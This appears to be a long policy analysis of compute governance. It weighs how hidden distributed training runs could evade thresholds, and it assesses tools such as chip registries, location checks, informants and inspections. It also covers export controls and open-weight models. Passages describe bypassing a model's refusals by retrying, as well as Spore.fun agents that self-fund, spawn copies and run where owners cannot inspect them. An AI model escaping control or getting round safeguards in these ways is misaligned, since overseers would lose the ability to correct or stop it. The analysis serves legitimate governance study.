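Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* is more reassuring. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told the newsletter that only about a dozen companies owned enough data centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Chips were scarce, many small data centres would cost millions or billions of dollars, and connecting them would take a lot of visible cable-laying. A government could therefore watch a short list of companies and their chip purchases. The article's main caveat was that reinforcement learning needs much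 less communication between sites.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated a distributed training run and concluded that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using groups of chips too small to require registration. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The calculation tests a draft treaty written to bring about that halt, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and make owners register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s.

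The result depends on a long extrapolation. The estimates of lost efficiency come from experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters, with at most 16 copies training at once. Rahman applies them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to up to 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind, used about a hundredth of the compute that Rahman expects to be feasible. Rahman is confident that hidden runs could cross the thresholds but much less sure of the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP.

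Crossing a threshold is also easier than matching the frontier. Rahman estimates that a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, because small sites limit the size of the model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Rahman considers this adjustment for small sites too harsh for some runs, but the paper's conclusion that hidden runs could match current frontier models still looks too strong.

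The two sides are closer than they first appear. Heim and Pilz wrote about frontier models, while Rahman's strongest evidence concerns fixed legal thresholds, which frontier models have already passed. Newer training methods work over ordinary internet connections, which weakens the argument about cables. But Rahman agrees that a large run needs a lot of money and staff, and thinks the extra cost makes hiding one unattractive for now.

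### How long a hidden run could last

A longer run needs fewer chips but gives investigators more time to find it. Rahman takes the upper limit from a formula that Epoch AI published in 2022. If a run lasts too long, a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first. So

longest sensible run = 1 ÷ (growth in chip performance per dollar + growth in training efficiency + growth in spending)

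Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. Each year, chip performance per dollar now grows 1.37-fold, the efficiency of training methods 3-fold and spending on the largest runs 3.5-fold, so the limit is 1 ÷ (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) ≈ 0.38 years, or four and a half months. The draft treaty would slow all three, and Rahman estimates that the limit would then be about two years.

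Strict rules would thus encourage violators to train slowly. Rahman found that hidden runs of only six months could still cross the thresholds.

### Rahman's ratings

Rahman rated six tools on how well they would work if governments adopted them, using judgement rather than measurement. The table lists the ratings beside the closest historical cases and adds two tools that Rahman did not rate.

| Tool | Closest historical case | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
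|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | Blocking Tor | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Blocking Tor | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | Controls on poker payments | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Undercover work in drug markets | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | The dummy servers in the Super Micro case | Medium | Medium | Low |
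| Registration based on memory as well as speed | Rewriting the rules after Nvidia redesigned its chips | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Financial investigation | The poker companies' fake shops | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Liability for software authors | Grokster and Tornado Cash | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

### Watching or slowing the internet

The sites in a hidden training run have to exchange updates, so a regulator could ask internet providers to look for this traffic. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so providers could examine only its volume, timing and destination. Rahman thinks that training traffic would not stand out enough, and that the people hiding it have the advantage.

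Chinese censors trying to block Tor had a public list of relays to start from, and one of their later rules would still have blocked some ordinary traffic by mistake. Someone looking for hidden training would have no such list. A false match would also do more harm, because it could send investigators to the home or office of someone who had done nothing wrong.

Slowing internet connections would work better. Rahman calculated that cutting the available speed from 100 to 10 megabits a second would raise the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run about ninetyfold, from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But the regulator wouldn't know which connections to slow, so it would have to slow everyone's, and the average American connection downloads at 310 megabits a second. Russia's approved lists of websites show that a government can impose this kind of restriction if it accepts the damage to everyone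 else, but few governments would accept that damage to enforce a rule on AI. A state with its own secret training programme would exempt that programme from the limit.

Regulators can also monitor electricity use and heat. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. These methods suit large sites, but they can't tell AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling without other evidence, and nobody has published a measurement of their false alarm rate.

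### Registering chips and checking where they are

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip, and owners would report every sale, transfer and scrapping. Rahman thinks a registry would be especially useful against hidden training, which wastes computing power and so needs more chips than an ordinary run. The hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly three times as much when the chips are spread across sites linked by 100-megabit connections as when they are in a single cluster.

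A registry depends on honest entries unless the chips can confirm them. One way to do this is to time a signal:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge.
2. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip answered, and measures how long the reply took.

Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

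greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies to a server within 4 milliseconds must be within 400 kilometres of it. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but would have to attack the chip's security to make it look closer.

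Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the location verification method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip, so it would not catch a customer who rents computing power under a false name.

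The location would at least give investigators of hidden training somewhere to look. Rahman adds that it would itself be a warning if many chips stopped responding at once.

The closest historical parallel is the effort to stop poker payments. American banks could judge the disguised deposits only from the paperwork. A chip registry would also attract false entries, but inspectors could check each entry against the physical chip. The Super Micro defendants allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto dummy servers, but a secret key inside a chip is much harder to move. False registry entries would also give prosecutors a simple charge, as lying to banks did in the poker cases.

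Chips already in use are harder to cover. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia's signed reports work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100 or H200. Rahman notes that many older chips cannot gain such features unless they already have suitable firmware, the basic software built into a device. A registry could still list these chips, but millions have changed hands with no such record.

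### Chips that limit themselves

Some proposals would go further and build enforcement into the chips. Under "offline licensing", a chip would stop working unless an authority periodically renewed its licence. Chips could also count their own operations, so that a regulator could check the FLOP a developer reports.

The counting circuits need not take up much space. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. But nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the chips would be in use. If work had begun in 2026, that point would come in late 2031 at the earliest and perhaps not until 2034. If Epoch AI's trends continued, decentralised training runs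 would catch up with the frontier around the middle of 2031, though their growth seems to have slowed.

Ansari thinks such a chip doesn't have to withstand every attack, as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspector could find. The seals that international inspectors put on nuclear material work this way.

Nvidia objects to any remote off-switch. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" and that hackers would find a way to use one. This is a strong argument against a secret switch, but researchers propose licensing that would be public and that buyers could examine. A flaw in it could still let an attacker shut down everyone's computers, including those of hospitals and banks.

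### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been smuggled to places they aren't allowed.

Whether companies can do this is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing or answer reporters' questions about it.

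In July 2026 legislators set out to add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. One of the other measures would stop Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. China's government called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last legislator whose approval they needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), but Congress still had to vote on the final text.

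The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 is weaker than the phrase "location tracking" suggests. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the Commerce Department could choose among about four mechanisms, including timed signals and "periodic" visits by auditors. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

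The quoted text also covers only chips that someone exports or moves within a foreign country, so it would not apply to a developer hiding a training run inside the United States on chips bought there. The bill would therefore help much more against smuggling than against hidden training in general.

Nvidia has begun to act without a law requiring it to. On 30 November 2026 it said that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips (often called neoclouds) would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for reporting a chip's identity and location. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

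### Paying informants

A hidden training run spread over many sites needs people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them could report it. Rahman recommends rewards modelled on those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. Such a scheme needs no new hardware and would work with chips already in use.

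Suppose that everyone who knows about a secret has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. Then

chance that at least one person reports it = 1 − 0.99^(number of people)

If each person involved in a hidden training run independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 10% with ten people and 87% with two hundred. These figures are invented, but they show why a rule that forces a developer to use more sites, and therefore more people, also makes informants more useful. The real chance would be lower, because someone who installs one rack of machines may not know what it is for.

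Undercover work was one of the more effective methods against drug markets on Tor, notably Silk Road 2 and Hansa. In both cases the weak point was the small group who ran the market, rather than the encryption. A training run also needs a few people who understand the whole system, and unlike a drug market's administrators, they would usually know one another's real names. Other markets replaced the ones that police closed, but a hidden training run would be harder to replace if someone reported it, because police could seize the chips.

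The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report chip smuggling to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Members of both chambers introduced it in 2025, and Rahman reports that the Senate had passed it by May 2026. It is separate from the three chip measures proposed for the defence bill. Rahman wants a similar programme for unauthorised training runs, because someone can hide a run without smuggling chips.

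Existing law gives such informants little protection. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but much of what worries AI employees is legal. A ban on unreported training would solve that problem for hidden runs, because the runs would be an offence.

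California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A 10% to 30% share of the largest fine would give an informant $100,000 to $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo had at stake. The SEC can offer large rewards because its penalties are large. Similar rewards for AI informants would need either much higher fines or a separate fund.

Rahman thinks whistleblower rewards would work poorly against states, because people inside a government's secret programme are hard to reach and risk far worse than losing their jobs.

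### Following the money

Rahman estimates that the hardware for a hidden training run as large as the one for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's biggest open model of 2024, would cost about $440 million, and that the hardware for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost several billion dollars. Rahman thinks purchases this large are easy to detect when a private company makes them in a market economy.

The chip smuggling cases suggest that bank records would not be enough to detect hidden training. In the Super Micro case, the manufacturer knew about all $2.5 billion worth of orders, but the buyer allegedly hid where the servers went. An investigator looking for hidden training would have the same difficulty, because a large chip purchase by a cloud company or a bank looks normal, and bank records don't show how the chips are used afterwards.

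Payment records helped expose the poker companies because they had to move deposits from thousands of customers every week, and each transfer gave a bank a chance to notice something odd. A developer hiding a training run buys its chips once or a few times, so banks have fewer chances to notice. It also pays for rent, electricity and wages throughout the run, but those payments are much smaller and harder to distinguish from other businesses' costs.

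Payments for training runs at the lower thresholds are also of ordinary size. Rahman calculates $31 million for 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of what one Chinese black-market dealer received for chips. Financial investigation is therefore most useful against the largest runs, and for tracing the owners of a site that someone else has already found. A government that pays for its own programme can keep the money out of commercial banks.

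Companies that rent out chips know more about how they are used. Heim and Pilz suggested a government programme for sharing information between cloud companies, so that a customer could not hide a run by dividing it among them. Nvidia already collects some of this information for itself. It now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it supplies any chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. Nvidia has not published the requirement.

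Lawful customers may reasonably object to the list. Nvidia sells to nearly everyone in the industry, so the list shows it which companies are expanding and by how much. A public authority holding the list would at least be subject to confidentiality laws, though it would also be a tempting target for spies.

### Arriving without warning

Inspectors who visit a site can count the chips, question the staff and copy the records. Rahman takes the idea of short-notice "challenge inspections" from arms control. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites under a treaty that took effect in 2011, but the inspections lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. Rahman gives the rate as 18 a year until 2022, but 18 was the annual limit for each side, and the inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

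The Super Micro case shows why notice of inspections should be short. The alleged conspirators had enough time before a Commerce Department visit to prepare a warehouse of dummy servers. Rehman raises the same concern about the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits, which an owner could anticipate.

Finding one site may reveal the others through its records and connections. But newer training methods let a run continue after losing some of its machines, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time. The poker seizures of April 2011 worked partly because prosecutors acted against the three largest poker websites on the same day.

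Inspectors also need to get an address from a registry, an informant or a financial investigation before they can inspect a site, which probably explains the rating of "medium" better than any weakness in the inspections themselves. A right to enter private premises at short notice needs legal limits, such as a warrant or a licence condition that the owner has accepted in advance. Otherwise a competitor could use a false tip to disrupt a rival.

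### Suing or prosecuting the people who write the software

A government might instead target developers of software for training AI across many sites. Rahman does not consider this, but the copyright and cryptocurrency cases give a fairly clear idea of what would happen.

Under the Grokster and Cox rulings, an American company can be liable for encouraging users to break copyright law, but not merely for knowing that some of them do. Training software has a stronger defence than file-sharing programs had. Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, large companies want such methods to join up data centres they lawfully own, and universities use them because they have few chips. A developer who advertised a program as a way to avoid the EU's threshold might be liable under a rule like the one in Grokster, but few would do that.

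The Tornado Cash cases went further, because the law on money transmission covers people who knowingly move the proceeds of crime. Lawmakers could similarly make it an offence to knowingly help an unlawful training run. Roman Storm's conviction suggests that such an offence would mainly catch people who keep running a service, such as the company that admits machines to a network or averages their updates. Anyone who only published code would be harder to convict, and a conviction would not remove the code from other people's computers.

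A broad law would harm openly published research. Companies that publish their methods are also the most likely to answer a regulator's questions, and such a law would give them a reason to stop publishing or move abroad. Making operators liable seems worthwhile, but making authors liable would probably do more harm than good.

### Counting memory as well as speed

President Biden's executive order defined a large group of chips by its total speed, and so does the draft treaty. But the size of the model a group can train depends on its memory. Some chips have more memory for their speed than others, so a limit on speed alone can miss groups of chips that can train larger models.

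Rahman proposes that owners should have to register any group of chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). By Rahman's estimate, this would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP run by about half and force the developer to operate about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. More sites mean more staff, purchases and premises, so the rule would also help informants and inspectors.

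Rahman expects little burden on lawful users, because research workstations and standard servers would fall below the limits. This is true of a server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. But a server with eight B200s has more than 1,400 gigabytes and is about as fast as 18 H100s, so it would exceed both limits. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least one such server. Universities and small firms are also buying these servers, and the burden will grow as chips improve. The regulator would have to either process very many registrations or raise the limits and leave more room for hidden runs.

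Something similar happened with American export controls. Nvidia designed the H800 and then the H20 to fit successive versions of the rules, and each improvement in the wording worked until the next product came out. A registration rule would need regular revision for the same reason.

### Audits of how companies use their chips

The other approach is to make companies that own many chips account for them. The current thresholds rely on developers to report on themselves, much as the CFTC relied on Intrade for seven years to turn away American customers.

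AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who would read companies' digital records and work on site beside staff at AI laboratories and data centres. They could question employees and examine the machines, as inspectors do at banks and nuclear power plants. The proposal's supporters think an unapproved training run would be very hard to hide at any company with inspectors.

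An audit also needs agreed rules on what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only one earlier set of public guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large technology companies. The paper's first principle is to count all the compute a project uses. Without such a rule, a company could leave out failed experiments or the generation of artificial training data and still believe its report was honest.

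Even a careful audit could miss a large training run. A company with 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at full speed. If auditors could account for 99% of that, the missing 1% would be 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU's threshold. At a third of full speed, which is more realistic, the missing 1% would still equal the threshold. Auditors would therefore have to examine individual jobs as well as totals, and companies would worry that trade secrets could leak from job records. Audits would also miss anyone who had not declared their chips, so they depend on a registry.

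### Governments that shelter violators

All of these tools are weaker against a government than against a private group. Rahman concludes that no single tool would defeat a determined state, but that a combination could reveal a secret programme. Rahman may be right about detection, though a government that finds a training run abroad still has to persuade the host country to stop it.

Antigua protected its bookmakers from arrest, but they still needed American banks. A country that shelters hidden training would need chips, nearly all of which come from a few foreign suppliers. This gives chip-exporting countries more leverage over such a country than the United States had over Antigua, at least for new chips, since those already delivered would keep working.

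The same hold makes cooperation harder. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for the United Nations' leadership, lists the ability to deny access to compute both as a reason countries could verify an AI agreement and as a reason the idea is contested, because some countries already use that ability for export controls. Congress is considering location checks meant to stop chips from reaching China. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept the same checks, run by American auditors, as proof that both countries are keeping a treaty. The alternative would be equipment that neither side could secretly alter, but Ansari found that the hardware most useful for verifying treaties was also the furthest from being ready.

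## After training: model files that anyone can copy

Most ways of finding a hidden training run depend on its scale, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks or months. The run produces a set of weights, stored as an ordinary computer file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, alter it and run the model on far fewer chips than training required.

### What it takes to run a large open model

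In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model in the world. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3*, the description Moonshot AI published with the files. The model has many blocks of parameters and uses only a few blocks for each token, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time (Leung's figure is about 50 billion). The rest must still be kept in memory.

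The files take up about 1.56 terabytes, which the average American internet connection could download overnight:

download time = 1.56 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 310 million bits per second ≈ 11 hours

Running the model takes one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or two servers with eight B200s each. DeepSeek used 2,048 older chips to train V3, which has about a quarter as many parameters.

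The use of models is therefore much harder to monitor than their training. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide, enough for some 785 clusters of 20,000 chips or roughly 400,000 installations of the size Kimi K3 needs. A chip registry like the one in the draft treaty that Rahman tested would still list those installations, because each has more computing power than 16 H100s. It would miss the machines that run smaller models. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, give the example of a compressed 27-billion-parameter model on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer.

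### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA in February 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the forum 4chan.

Meta sent takedown requests to websites that carried the weights or helped people download them, much as the record companies had done with Napster's successors. The requests didn't affect copies people already had, and BitTorrent needs no central server that Meta could have asked a court to shut down. Within weeks, programmers had the smaller versions running on laptops. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

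Anyone who knew the history of file sharing could have predicted most of this. When a company gets leaked weights removed from one website, it achieves about as much as the police did by closing kino.to, because thousands of people may still have the files.

A government that fears a model could help someone attack a power grid has to worry about every copy, which owners of music and film copyrights did not have to do. But people still want old songs, while few had any reason to use the leaked LLaMA a year later. An outdated model can still do the same harm as when it was new, but defenders have had more time to prepare.

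### Open-weight models in 2026

Most open weights now come from companies that publish them on purpose. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models. Hu and Rong think developers who cannot match the largest companies' computing budgets publish weights to attract other developers to their models.

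*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The models also attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step job that would take a human expert around 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched closed models released four months before it. On the network, it got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

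This estimate rests on two open models and covers only hacking. It is also weak evidence of how soon open models will match the large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart later jointly tested Kimi K3. It did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

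Publishing a model's weights permanently gives up most safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban customers or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which people with the weights can often undo. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI got past the refusal without undoing that training, by trying a few more times. A full run on the simulated network cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with a closed model, though the cheaper model got less far.

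### What export controls can reach

American export rules have mostly not restricted published weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it did not cover open models, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion because it left most open development outside the controls. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open models, as Export Compliance Daily reported.

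The government found it much easier to act against closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to extra safeguards. GLM-5.2 came out the day after the order, according to an essay on the legal website Lawfare, and nobody could have switched that model off once people had downloaded it.

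*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, September 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, and that export controls can still help, "but only at the right chokepoints". The June order worked because Anthropic was such a chokepoint. After a release, regulators have to look for what people still need in order to use the model and what its developer needs to build the next one.

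Kimi K3's files are available on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. A government could order the site to remove them, but people who wanted the model would probably find it elsewhere, as The Pirate Bay's British users did with films. Requiring websites to check who downloads a model would end open access while doing little about misuse at home, according to an article in Just Security.

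Users of the largest models need chips, which many will rent. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* therefore gives more weight to cloud services, identity checks and monitoring than to keeping chips from rivals. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly argues that the firms providing access to a model are often best placed to stop abuse. This seems right for Kimi K3, which few people could run at home, but not for a model that fits on a desktop computer.

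The law on rented access is also unsettled. The June order treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, pointed out that the Commerce Department had consistently said that using cloud software was not an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. An essay for the Harvard Law Review called the question open. The export rule of November 2026 largely avoids the question by requiring licences for the chips that go into a data centre.

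Finally, the developer has to train the next model. Chip controls apply to that run as they did to the last, despite smuggling. Chinese developers may also depend on American models. Officials in Washington have accused them of training their models on the answers of closed American ones, a form of distillation. If the accusation is right, American companies could slow the open models by cutting off accounts that collect answers in bulk.

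Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining compute thresholds for training with limits on access to running models, because people will find a way around any single point of control. These measures would not recall existing models, but they could make the strongest ones harder to use at scale and delay their successors.

### Licensing weights before release

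A government that wants to prevent a dangerous release has to act before the weights are public. On 2 June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary review of powerful new models before release (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* says that open models were left out of the review after an industry campaign against banning them. The article agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

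Compulsory licensing could conflict with the US First Amendment's protection of free speech if weights count as speech. Lawyers disagree about whether they do. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights are mainly instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Another Lawfare essay disagrees, treating language models as "pure speech" because they model human expression. Under that view, courts would examine any restriction very strictly.

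*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposed that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Courts have long applied such protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required that a film censorship board decide quickly, that it go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and that the court rule promptly.

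Vagle's approach is sensible, because a law written this way could survive whichever side wins. But a regulator with a short deadline might have to decide before it had finished testing a model for dangerous abilities. An American licence would also apply mainly to American developers, who publish few of the strongest open models.

### The case for openness

Few people who worry about open weights want to ban them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which sells closed models, opposed a ban that July.

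Open models let people run a powerful model without having to build one. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to build their own, which Schiffer (2026) gives as an argument for openness in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can study the weights directly, as AISI's staff do for some of their safety work.

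Users of open models also depend less on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. The June order, a single letter from Washington, cut off customers around the world from two models for almost three weeks. People with downloaded weights could not lose access this way. But regulators need the power to cut off access when a model proves dangerous, so this independence comes at the expense of their control.

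Some writers, including Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) in *Beyond the Binary*, reject a simple choice between open and closed models. Hedlin wants the United States to spend tens of billions of dollars on safer open models, partly by promising to pay developers whose models meet set standards. The plan depends on researchers finding ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and add safeguards that users cannot easily strip out, as Hedlin hopes they will. However, Hu and Rong cite a 2026 review that found no standard safety tool reliable for open weights.

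### Whether anyone is left to regulate

Hu and Rong divide decentralised AI systems, which run without a central owner, into six layers: the weights, the training, the chips, the software that turns a model into an agent, the agent's identity, and the power to override it. They argue more broadly that decentralising several of these layers, even partly, can leave a regulator with no effective target.

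They describe two ways this can happen. In an "accountability gap", nobody can identify a responsible person. In an "incapacitation gap", the authorities know who is responsible, but that person cannot stop the system. Their most extreme example is Spore.fun, a project whose AI agents issue their own cryptocurrency, pay for their own computing and create new agents. The agents run inside sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect.

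The blockchain cases are a fair test of the first gap, and they are evidence against it. Ooki DAO's founders had given up control of their program, but the CFTC still won a judgment against the DAO after serving the lawsuit on the founders. The agency also fined Polymarket, which had decentralised only part of its business.

The founders of Ooki DAO and Polymarket used their real names. Someone who releases an agent anonymously and never profits from it could be much harder to find, so these two cases don't show that a responsible person always exists.

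There is better evidence for the second gap. Hu and Rong's example is Tornado Cash, which kept running after one of its developers was convicted. But they acknowledge that its use fell sharply under the sanctions, so a regulator who cannot stop a program may still be able to make most people stop using it.

Open-weight models fit the second gap. Moonshot AI is publicly known to have published Kimi K3, but it cannot recall the model. People who run a copy are also responsible for what they do with it, and police can arrest a hacker whichever model they used.

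Hu and Rong propose building limits into the infrastructure that agents run on, such as caps on the resources agents can use. Somebody would have to write those limits and persuade or compel the infrastructure's operators to adopt them. Hu and Rong accept this and say it shifts attention towards the people who build the infrastructure. These builders include chip designers, cloud companies and blockchain developers, and regulators already know how to find many of them.
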